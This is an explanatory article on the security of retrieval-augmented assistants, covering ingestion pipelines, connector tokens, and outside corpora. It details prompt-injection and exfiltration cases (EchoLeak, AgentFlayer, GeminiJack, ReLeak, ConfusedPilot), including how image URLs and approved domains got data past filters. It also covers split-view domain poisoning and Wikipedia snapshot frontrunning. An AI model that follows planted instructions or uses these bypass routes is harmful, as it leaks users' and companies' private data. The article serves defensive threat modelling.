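# Securing the data that feeds AI retrieval systems: connectors, outside corpora and write access to the index

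## How a retrieval index is filled, and who can write to it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. RAG has spread because a language model by itself can draw only on its training data, which will not include a particular company's leave policy or last week's support tickets. With RAG, the model can answer questions about both, and it doesn't need retraining when the policy changes.

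The documents a RAG system can draw on are called its knowledge base, or corpus. The system usually searches a retrieval index, which is a copy of the knowledge base prepared for searching, rather than the original documents. Software refreshes this copy from wherever the originals are stored. An attacker who can influence the stored text can therefore steer the system's answers without changing the model or the user's question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central problem of the field.

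For example, employees at an invented company of 2,000 people ask a help-desk assistant about holidays, expenses, passwords and broken laptops. The assistant's index draws on five sources: a wiki that the human resources (HR) department maintains, a shared drive, a mailbox for support requests, a ticket queue, and the public documentation site of one of the company's software vendors.

### From wiki page to answer

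Suppose HR publishes a wiki page on annual leave, and one paragraph says that employees may carry five unused days into the next year. A connector (software that reads an outside system and passes its content to an index or a model) signs in to the wiki and downloads the page and its metadata. By default, Microsoft's connector for Confluence, a widely used wiki product, collects the title, creator, last editor, dates and web address.

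Next, a parser strips out menus and layout and returns plain text. This is easy for a wiki page but much harder for a scanned PDF or a spreadsheet. A splitter then cuts the text into chunks, the passages the system indexes and retrieves. A whole handbook would match a narrow question poorly and use up the space in the model's input. A single sentence may lose the context needed to understand it, so many splitters let neighbouring chunks overlap.

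An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have embeddings that are close together. The index stores the chunk, its embedding and its metadata. These steps, from fetching to storage, make up the ingestion pipeline, which runs before anyone asks a question.

Now an employee types: how many days of unused leave can I carry over? The embedding model converts the question into numbers too, and the search compares them with the numbers stored for each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one draws them as arrows from the same point. For a question q and a chunk d it is

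cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

Take embeddings of only three numbers, and let the question be (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

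| Chunk | Embedding | Inner product with question | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR wiki, carrying over leave | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Old ticket, wrong leave balance | (0, 2, 0) | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| HR wiki, sick leave | (0, 3, 4) | 12 | 5 | 0.48 |
| Vendor site, network settings | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |

The system keeps the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k. With k = 2, it passes the wiki paragraph and the old ticket to the model, which uses them to answer "five days."

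Then somebody opens a new ticket that repeats the question almost word for word and adds a wrong answer. If its embedding is (6, 8, 0), the inner product is 50, the length is 10, and the cosine similarity is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1.00. The new ticket now ranks first and the wiki paragraph second, and the old ticket falls out of the top two, although nobody has edited or deleted anything. A second ticket of the same kind would push out the wiki paragraph as well, leaving the model with only false text to read. The score measures how close a text is to the question and doesn't account for whether the text is true, who wrote it or how old it is.

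Working systems use the same method on a larger scale. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) uses embeddings of 384 numbers, with each vector scaled to length one so that the inner product equals the cosine similarity without any division. The search in that study compares the question with every stored passage. Very large indexes use approximate methods to save time, and many products add keyword matching. The study's prompt also tells the model to answer only from the supplied context, and otherwise to reply that it does not have enough information. This discourages invention, but it also makes the answer depend more on whatever the search returned.

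### Five sources and their writers

A write path is any route by which a person or program can get text into the index. The help-desk assistant has at least five, and they differ a good deal in who may use them, who reads the text before it is indexed, and how long it takes to arrive.

The timing figures come from Microsoft's documentation. By default, Microsoft's connectors for Confluence and Jira, a ticketing system, pick up new and changed content every 15 minutes. For SharePoint, its document-sharing service, Microsoft states that new documents on sites open to two or more people enter the index daily, while edits to documents already indexed take effect at once. According to the same page, a user's own mailbox is indexed in near real time, but shared mailboxes are unsupported, so the example company must be using another connector for its support mailbox. For websites, Microsoft recommends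 a full recrawl every one to two weeks, with faster updates only where the site offers a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages. That guidance is for a company's own websites, but this example applies it to a crawler aimed at a vendor's site. The writers and reviewers in the table are those of the invented company.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who reviews the text first | How soon it becomes searchable |
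|---|---|---|---|
| HR wiki | 40 HR staff | Nobody; colleagues may correct a page later | Within about 15 minutes |
| Shared drive | All 2,000 employees | Nobody | Daily for new files, at once for edits |
| Support mailbox | Anyone with an email address | A spam filter | Depends on the connector; near real time for a personal mailbox |
| Ticket queue | 2,000 employees and 150 contractors | Nobody; a support agent reads the ticket, often after indexing | Within about 15 minutes |
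| Vendor's documentation site | 25 writers at the vendor | The vendor's editors, nobody at the company | One to two weeks, sooner with a sitemap |

Anyone who can write to at least one source, and so appears in at least one row, can write to the index. The wiki, the drive and the ticket queue together give 2,150 people, because the 40 HR staff are already counted as employees. The vendor adds 25, for a total of 2,175, and the mailbox adds anyone else who can send email. The company's list of index administrators, which an auditor would probably ask for first, has three names.

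Default settings can further widen who can write to the index. Unless an administrator narrows the scope, the Confluence connector indexes all pages and blogs in every space of the wiki, and the Jira connector indexes every issue in every project. A company that connects its whole wiki to index its HR pages therefore also lets people who edit pages on office parties and abandoned projects add text to the index.

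The union is too broad a measure of the danger to any one employee, who is exposed only to people who can write documents that employee may read. If a ticket is visible only to its author and the support team, and the index keeps that restriction, a false statement in the ticket can reach the support team but not the finance director. Support staff are then the most exposed people in the company, because they may read everybody's tickets. The restriction doesn't help with the vendor's site if the company uses a connector like Microsoft's for websites, which makes its results visible to everyone in the organisation.

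Researchers describe the typical deployment differently. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the ordinary RAG corpus as having sources known in advance and limited write access, in contrast to agents that search the open web. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, assume instead that more than one party can write to the knowledge base, through a wiki, a crawl or user uploads. The help-desk assistant partly fits both descriptions, because the company knows all five of its sources but not everyone who writes to them. Mohanty and colleagues point out that FAISS, a common open-source library for similarity search, has no mechanism for recording who owns a document or controlling who may add one, so the surrounding system has to supply both.

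### Three harms

The false ticket about leave is an example of false evidence. The search finds a relevant passage and the model reports its contents, so the employee gets a wrong answer even though every component worked as designed.

Planted text can also carry an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An email to the support mailbox might tell the assistant to direct every employee with a password problem to an outside address. If the assistant has tools for tasks such as closing tickets or sending mail, the instructions can also make it take actions. Mohanty and colleagues treat this separately from the corruption of facts, and their defence addresses only facts.

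Disclosure, the remaining harm, is the release of content to someone without permission to see it, and it need not involve planted text. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that an attacker needs only to ask questions to extract the contents of a knowledge base, but needs write access to corrupt it. Refusing to quote a document may not prevent disclosure. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes someone questioning a medical assistant until it becomes clear whether a particular diagnosis is in the index, which may reveal something about a named patient. Ordinary employees can also cause disclosure by accident, when they ask a question and a badly guarded index returns the salary file.

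It is worth keeping these harms separate because they need different controls. A correct permission check stops the salary file from reaching the wrong person, but it doesn't stop a false statement in a document that everyone is entitled to read. A filter that looks for commands will miss an ordinary sentence with a wrong number in it. The harms can still occur together, for example when a planted instruction causes the assistant to reveal something confidential.

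Other classifications include two more kinds of attack. Xu and colleagues include attacks on availability, in which planted text makes the assistant refuse legitimate questions. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) adds attacks on fairness, which bias the answers about a demographic group. Attackers can carry out both kinds through false evidence or instructions, so neither needs a separate explanation of how it enters the index.

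Research seems to have focused much more on planting content than on preventing it at the point of entry. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 cover attacks that work mainly by planting content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers cover defences that act mainly on the knowledge base itself, through integrity checks, provenance or repair. These are counts of papers, not of incidents.

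### The attacker who can only insert

Most measurements in this field concern an attacker who can insert crafted documents into the corpus but cannot read or delete those already there. Tran and colleagues, who define the attacker this way, call the assumption realistic for knowledge bases that draw on public sites such as Wikipedia. Mohanty and colleagues also assume that the attacker can insert only a limited number of documents and cannot alter the search software, the embeddings or the model.

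Experiments within these limits vary in the number of documents and in what the attacker knows. PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack on which much later work builds, plants five documents per question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) plants one. Its attacker picks a set of questions, chooses a wrong answer for each, and adds a single document per question before the system builds its index. The attacker drafts the text with a separate language model, without using the parameters or outputs of the target's language model or knowing which embedding model the target runs. Researchers call this a black-box setting. In a white-box setting, the attacker has full access to a component, such as an embedding model that anyone can download, and can tune the planted text against it. In both settings, researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's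 chosen answer or takes the attacker's chosen action.

All such results show what happens once a document is in the corpus, and *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves aside whether any particular deployment would let the attacker put it there. For the help-desk assistant, the table of writers shows that a contractor can add a document by opening a ticket and a stranger can add one by sending an email. Mohanty and colleagues likewise count anyone who can edit a shared wiki page as an attacker of this kind, with no inside access required.

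An insider is more dangerous in a way that the standard experiments miss. An HR employee with valid credentials can open the genuine page on annual leave and change five days to fifteen. The altered page already ranks first, so the attacker doesn't need to get a new document into the top-k. Mohanty and colleagues discuss RAGShield, a defence built against this kind of attacker. Its example is a published tax deduction that somebody changes from $15,000 to $15,500. In the RAGShield experiments, the cosine similarity between the original and altered text stayed above 0.999, which leaves almost nothing for a defence based on unusual embeddings to detect.

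An attacker who compromises a supplier controls an entire source or a component of the retrieval system. Someone who breaks into the vendor's documentation site can rewrite or remove every page on it, including any true statement that might have competed with a false one. Other suppliers provide the parser or the embedding model. Tran and colleagues describe attacks in which the embedding model has been secretly trained to retrieve the attacker's documents when a question contains a chosen trigger phrase.

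An index administrator, or anyone who steals an administrator's password, can tamper with the index without access to the sources. Depending on the product, they may be able to add an entry under any author's name, delete the genuine one, read restricted chunks and change the permissions on them. The wiki would still show the correct page while the assistant gave the wrong answer, so a review of the sources would find nothing. *In RAG We Trust?* studies a similar attacker, who cannot choose which passages the search returns but does not need to, because the attacker rewrites them before they reach the model, for instance through a compromised cache.

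### How planting differs from poisoning training data

An attacker can also corrupt a language model by planting text in its training data. This is easy to confuse with planting text in a retrieval index because both attacks begin with a planted document. The training attack is slow because somebody has to collect the text into a dataset, the text has to survive filtering, and the developer has to train and release a model. The text then takes effect through small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A document in a retrieval index doesn't change the weights. It takes effect when a matching question brings it into the model's input, which for a wiki page or a ticket may be 15 minutes after somebody wrote it.

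A planted document also has a narrower reach than a corrupted model, which carries its fault into every product that uses it. The document affects only the systems that index it, and only their answers to questions for which it ranks high enough to be retrieved. It can keep affecting those answers for as long as it stays in the index.

Bad data is easier to remove from an index than from a model's weights. No single entry in the weights corresponds to one bad document, so removing it reliably may require retraining. An index stores the bad chunk as a separate item that an administrator can find and delete, and the same model then answers from the remaining chunks without retraining.

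Deleting an item at the source does not always remove it from the index promptly. Microsoft's connector guidance distinguishes an incremental crawl, which collects only new and changed items, from a full crawl, which goes through the whole source. Incremental crawls do not handle deletions, so a deleted item stays in the index until the next full crawl. With the Confluence defaults, a false page can enter the index within 15 minutes and stay for up to a day after HR deletes it. In an older Microsoft setup guide, administrators can schedule crawls as rarely as every four weeks, and full crawls on that schedule could keep the page searchable for most of a month. An attacker could use this gap by publishing a page, waiting for the incremental crawl and then deleting the page. The assistant could still quote the text, but anyone who checked the live wiki would not find it.

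Copies later in the pipeline can also outlast the chunk. Mohanty and colleagues note that if a system caches its answers, a poisoned answer persists after the offending document is removed. Someone will also need to tell an employee who has already booked fifteen days of leave on the assistant's advice that the advice was wrong.

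## Connectors: whose authority they use and what they let in

A connector can read a wiki or a mailbox only with somebody's permission. For this, most cloud services use OAuth, a standard that gives software limited access to an account without revealing the password. Suppose an employee wants an assistant to search the files in her cloud drive. The assistant sends her to the drive's own sign-in page, which lists the permissions the assistant is requesting (called scopes), such as reading every file she can open. If she consents, the drive issues an access token, a string of characters that the connector sends with every request.

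Access tokens often expire after about an hour, so the drive usually also issues a refresh token, which the connector can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again. An access token normally works for whoever presents it, so a thief who copies one doesn't need the employee's password or the code on her phone. A stolen refresh token can extend that access for months, though the thief may also need the connector's own credentials to use it.

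### Personal and organisation-wide access

The token in this example carries one employee's access. An administrator can instead authorise a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, to read every mailbox or drive in the organisation. This saves 2,000 employees from clicking through a consent page. *eSapiens* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a vendor's description of its own product, advertises more than twenty connectors for services such as Outlook, SharePoint and Slack, each of which needs only a single OAuth or service-account authorisation. A thief needs to steal only that authorisation to get the same access.

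Some connectors search the source live instead of copying its documents into an index. When the user asks a question, they pass it to the source's own search and give the results to the model. Many of these connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes as a standard interface between language models and outside data and tools. When a live connector uses a personal token, the source applies its own permissions to each request. A deleted file also disappears from the results as soon as it disappears from the source. However, answers are only as fast and as good as the source's search.

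Connectors that copy documents use the full and incremental crawls described earlier, and those of eSapiens fetch changes every one to five minutes. The table shows what each choice means for security, based on how the designs work rather than on measurements.

| Choice | What a thief of the token can read | Which strangers' content gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Personal token | Whatever one employee can open, within the scopes | Email and invitations sent to that employee, and files outsiders share with her |
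| Organisation-wide service account | Whatever all the covered employees can open, within the scopes | The same kinds of content, sent to any covered employee |
| Live search | The source as it stands, while the token works | Anything in the source when the user asks |
| Copy in an index | The source; reading the copy takes a separate break-in | Anything present at the last crawl, including some items since deleted |
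| Full crawl | The whole source, old files included | Years of old outside mail, all at once |
| Incremental update | Usually the whole source, because the same token often serves both kinds of crawl | New outside mail and files, within minutes |

Mailboxes and calendars let in outside content by design, and many calendars display an invitation before the recipient accepts it. Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked assistants built on Gemini, Google's language model, by putting instructions in an email or a meeting invitation and waiting for the user to ask about her messages or events. In their demonstrations, this switched on appliances in the user's home or started a video recording. Shared files are a similar route, because a stranger can often make a document appear in an employee's drive by sharing it with her email address.

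### The confused deputy

An outside email is dangerous mainly because the connector also has access to everything else, so the email can affect more than answers about itself. Computer scientists call this a confused-deputy problem, in which a program with wide access acts on behalf of someone with little.

Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file in the same directory. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records, without checking whether the user was allowed to write to that file.

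*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applied Hardy's idea to RAG. When an employee asks an assistant a question, the assistant can read everything she is allowed to read, so a search for passwords passes the permission check whether the request came from her or from a retrieved document. The model receives her question and the retrieved text as a single input, with no reliable boundary between instructions and reference material.

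RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that an obvious remedy, making the model ignore every instruction in retrieved text, would also break legitimate requests. If a manager asks for a summary of last season's sales that follows the company's guide to writing summaries, the model has to follow the instructions in the guide.

### A colleague who cannot touch the original

The attacker in *ConfusedPilot* is an employee who can create and share documents. The researchers filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions and passages, and queried it through Copilot for Microsoft 365. They illustrate the attacks with an invented clothing company, where a sales manager files a report that shows jacket sales rising and a saleswoman files a false one that shows them falling. A director then asks Copilot how jackets are selling.

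With only the false report in place, Copilot presented both sets of figures and linked to both documents, so the director could see that they conflicted. When the saleswoman added a sentence claiming that her document took precedence over all others, Copilot reported only her figures. Another added sentence made Copilot omit the citation, and a third, which labelled the contents confidential, made it refuse to answer the question. The saleswoman could therefore keep the manager's report out of Copilot's answer without having permission to edit or hide it.

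With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one planted, the answer changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 planted, it took 406 seconds. Copilot kept using a planted document for about 42 seconds after its deletion and a genuine one for 164 seconds. These times were somewhat longer when the author removed only the relevant text and kept the file. An answer from a deleted file carried a link that no longer worked, which would make the author harder to identify. These delays are far shorter than the delay of up to a day under the Confluence defaults described earlier.

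The study shows that the attacks could work on the 2024 product, but not how reliably, because it reports times but no success rates. It does not describe any fix by Microsoft. The researchers suggest scanning retrieved documents for suspicious instructions, but acknowledge that a scanner would miss some and block some harmless text.

### One email from a stranger

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that the security firm Aim Security discovered in January 2025, allowed someone with no account at the target company to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). The employee did not have to open it. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search returned the email along with internal material. Instructions in the email then caused Copilot to pick out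 the most sensitive information in its input and write it into the web address of an image. When her browser tried to load the image, it sent that address, including the sensitive information, to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had protections against each part of this attack, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier that looks for injected instructions missed the email because the text read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in an alternative way. The browser could load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email included an instruction not to mention the email.

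The email also had to rank highly for a question the attacker could not see. The researchers wrote one long message with sections on common office subjects, such as leave and joining the company, and repeated the instructions in each section. At least one of the resulting chunks was then likely to match whatever the employee asked. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

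*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Ravia says that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives Microsoft's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database's as 7.5. Nobody has reported an attack on a customer.

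### The same leak at OpenAI and Google

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, made public in August 2025, describes an attack that used ChatGPT's connectors to services such as Google Drive. The attacker hid instructions in a document in tiny white text. When the victim uploaded it and asked for a summary, ChatGPT instead searched the victim's connected Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach other services, and put them in the address of an image.

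OpenAI had anticipated this kind of leak and checked image addresses before displaying the images. The check stopped the researchers' first attempt. They then moved the image to Microsoft's Azure storage service, which the check allowed and which let them log every request to their own files, including the keys in the address. Zenity Labs demonstrate the attack with an uploaded document. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough, because an ordinary question could lead ChatGPT to retrieve it from her Drive. It adds that the method could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents, though that is enough to steal a key.

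GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. The security firm Noma reported it to Google in June 2025 and published it that December. Paganini (2025) describes the attack in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. The attacker shared a document or sent an email or calendar invitation containing instructions to search for terms such as "budget" or "acquisition". An employee's routine search for budget plans retrieved the planted item. Gemini then searched the other Google services it could reach and put the results in the address of an outside image.

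An administrator chooses which sources Gemini Enterprise may search. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma's researchers as saying that the system then has persistent access to those sources for every user's questions. The administrator's choice therefore determined which data a planted instruction could reach. Paganini also repeats a claim that a single injection could extract years of email and entire document stores. This seems too strong for the method shown, since a web address holds only a limited amount of text. The instruction could probably make the system search all that material, but sending it out would have taken many requests.

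### What the repairs changed

All three companies closed the routes the researchers had demonstrated. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips the alternative link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot in some contexts. OpenAI blocked the route Zenity Labs had used, though The Decoder says the underlying method is still possible. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product. Noma says the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. However, one of its researchers said in SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google had not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders cannot check how complete the fix is.

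Language models still receive instructions and retrieved material mixed together. Microsoft (2025) calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of current language models and says that detecting it with certainty is still an open research problem. The company distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot succeed. It says it tries to ensure that a successful injection does no harm, mainly by blocking known ways of sending data out, so its approach does not depend on blocking every injection.

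This approach works only if the vendor finds every route by which data can leave, and in 2026 researchers kept finding new ones. The team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in December under the name ReLeak. Each began with an email the victim did not need to open. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, one sent data through an image address that Microsoft's Bing search engine fetched. In another, Copilot created an office file containing a web address, which Microsoft's background services then visited. The third ran code in an environment that was supposed to have no outside network access. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's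 *ReLeak*. The researchers know of no affected customers.

Restricting the employee's browser does not help when a vendor's server makes the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an earlier case, ShadowLeak, in which an email steered ChatGPT's Deep Research feature through a connected Gmail account. OpenAI's servers sent out the stolen data, so the victim's company might find no trace of the theft on its machines. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests.

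Two more disclosures by the security firm Varonis in 2026 show that the attacker's instructions need not come from a document. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, in which the instructions arrived in a link to a genuine Microsoft address and one click exposed emails, calendar entries and files. CoSnitch, disclosed in August, also began with a link and mainly affected the consumer version of Copilot. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall'assistente stesso* explains that Gmail and Google Drive accepted the requests because they came from a properly authorised identity. This is the same problem that Hardy's compiler had. Microsoft has fixed both flaws.

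### When the supplier loses the tokens

An attacker who has a connector's token can use its access directly, without having to trick the connector. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, to read the data of Salesloft's customers. Many of those customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases.

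*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the investigation. From as early as 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves queried Salesforce and exported large volumes of data, which they then searched for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Support cases are a good place to look because customers sometimes paste credentials into them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google stresses that the theft was not caused by a flaw in the core Salesforce platform, which was answering requests that carried valid tokens.

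Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost nothing. Google's report does not give the number of victims. The intrusion had started much earlier. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert to clients from the law firm MWE, says Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June.

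The thieves also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in what Google calls a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift. If a company had given Drift organisation-wide access to mail, the same theft could have exposed all its mailboxes.

### What the controls cost

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, observes that these leaks require three things: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, but the system may still give a false answer, as *ConfusedPilot* showed with no outside connection.

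Narrow scopes reduce the private data a connector can read. The help-desk assistant needs the HR pages of the wiki and perhaps one folder on the shared drive, so its connector should not be able to open the finance folder. Narrowing scopes is a good place to start because it limits the data that either a stolen token or a planted instruction can expose. However, the assistant cannot answer questions about anything outside its permitted sources, and somebody has to update the list of sources when HR moves its pages. Many services also offer only coarse scopes, such as all files or none. Microsoft lets administrators use sensitivity labels to control which files Copilot may use, but people who are entitled to a labelled file may then lose Copilot's help with it.

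Per-user tokens limit the damage from one stolen token to one person's data. They would not have stopped EchoLeak or AgentFlayer, where the attacker wanted the data that the victim could open. They also help less against a break-in at the supplier, because a supplier that stores 2,000 employees' tokens in one place can lose them all at once. Their main benefit in that case is that employees who never connected the service have no token to lose, as with the Drift mailboxes. The drawbacks are that each user has to consent separately, connections break when people leave, and sources without a personal owner, such as a ticket queue, still need some kind of shared account.

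Excluding files shared from outside would have blocked one of GeminiJack's routes in, but not the emails or invitations. A company that works closely with clients would lose a lot by excluding these files, since shared contracts and project plans are often the documents its staff most want to search. The loss would be small for the help-desk assistant, because few questions about leave depend on files from outside.

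Outside mail is harder to exclude. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources into levels of trust and answering each question from a single level, using internal material by default and outside mail only on request. They write that this would make EchoLeak fail by design, yet their own comparison of eight defences marks it as failing to stop an automatic leak. They ran no experiments, so the comparison cannot settle whether the defence would work. Keeping outside mail separate should at least stop a stranger's email from steering an answer built on internal files. But an employee could no longer ask whether a supplier's quotation fits the department's budget, because the answer needs both kinds of material. Copied text also has to keep its original trust level. Otherwise, if a support agent pastes an outside email into a ticket, the connector will treat it as a colleague's text.

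A help-desk assistant loses less from blocking outbound links and images, because its answers rarely need a picture from another website. Users lose clickable links to outside documentation and have to look up those pages themselves. A list of approved domains keeps some of those links, but EchoLeak and AgentFlayer both got data out through approved domains. Checkmarx, a security firm, quotes Google as saying that Gemini does not display outside images, yet GeminiJack used one in Gemini Enterprise, so the protection either did not cover that product or failed. The block should be strict and has to apply to the vendor's servers as well as to the browser. A customer usually cannot verify this and has to rely on the vendor.

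When an assistant must send something, the user can approve it first. In Microsoft's example, Copilot in Outlook drafts an email but leaves the user to send it. Approval takes time, and people who see many requests may stop reading them.

An inventory of connectors helps a company find the tokens that everybody has forgotten. For each connector, it should record who approved it, which scopes it has, where the supplier keeps the token and when the token expires. After the Drift theft, Google told affected companies to review every integration connected to Drift and replace its credentials, which is slow if a company must first find out what it connected. Expiry helps only if it also covers refresh tokens. If the thieves took Drift's tokens by the end of June, any that expired within 30 days and could not be renewed would have been useless by 8 August. The drawback is that somebody must reapprove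 each connector every month, and the index goes out of date whenever they miss one.

Revoking a token does not undo everything done while the token was valid. In CoSnitch, a malicious page could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. Varonis found that these instructions could survive both a password change and the withdrawal of authorisation. An administrator who disconnects an assistant after an attack should therefore inspect its stored memory too.

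## Outside corpora: websites, encyclopedias, documentation registries and datasets

The vendor's documentation site is the only one of the help-desk assistant's five sources that another organisation runs. Someone at the company presumably read some of its pages and found them accurate before adding it. Since then, the crawler has returned every week or two and copied whatever the vendor's server sent. The text at the approved address can change without anyone at the company noticing.

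Other organisations take in far more outside text than this. They load copies of Wikipedia, download public datasets, or connect coding assistants to collections of software documentation. Strangers write most of this material and can keep changing it after an organisation has decided to trust it.

### Lapsed domains and split-view poisoning

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what it would cost to exploit such changes. They studied training data, but the weaknesses come from how people collect material from the web, so a retrieval corpus collected the same way has them too.

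Many large image datasets contain the web addresses of images rather than the images themselves. LAION-5B is a list of five billion image addresses with captions, because the images would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the list and fetch each image from its original website, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled it. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what an address serves during that gap, so later users receive something the maintainers never saw.

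The attacker can do this without breaking into any website, because website owners only rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anybody can register the name and answer requests for the old addresses. The new owner doesn't need to know when the next download will happen, because every later download will fetch the new content.

In LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million images, 0.71% of the images were on domains that had expired by August 2022. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. Older lists tended to have a larger share of images on expired domains. In PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010, the share was 6.48%. COYO-700M took its maintainers nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already lapsed by the day it was released. An attacker could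 have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images that day for less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests they received, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements on it.

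An attacker who targets a retrieval index needs to control much less than 0.01% of the corpus, since one page may be enough if the system retrieves it for the right question. For example, the vendor might move its documentation to a new domain and let the old one lapse while the company's crawler still has the old one on its list. Anyone could then buy the old domain for the price of one registration and put text into the help-desk index at the next crawl.

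### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker can edit Wikipedia articles, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. However, Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If an attacker times a false edit so that it is present when the snapshot software reaches the article, the snapshot keeps it even after a volunteer corrects the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

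The attack depends on knowing when the software will reach a given article. At the time of the study, snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several copies of the software worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of their identification numbers, at almost the same pace every time. An attacker could therefore estimate the time t for an article from the previous snapshot:

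t ≈ start of this snapshot + (t in the previous snapshot − start of the previous snapshot)

If the previous snapshot began at 02:00 and reached the article at 11:00, and the new one begins at 03:00, the software should reach the article at about noon. Wikipedia publishes the time each snapshot started but not the time it reached each article. The researchers could work that out to within about half an hour by checking which edits the previous snapshot included.

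The attacker then has to time the edit. If it comes too early, a volunteer may undo it before the software copies the article, and if it comes too late, the software has already copied the article. With the best timing, Carlini and colleagues estimate that false edits could have entered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English, with the highest estimate at 25.3%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when the software will reach each article.

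These figures are estimates, because the researchers made no edits. Nobody could vandalise 6.5% of Wikipedia, since its administrators would block the accounts long before that. But the estimate assumes one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a single article could try again at every snapshot. If a company loads a bad snapshot into its index, its assistant will repeat the false text until the company loads a newer one.

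### What has changed since 2023

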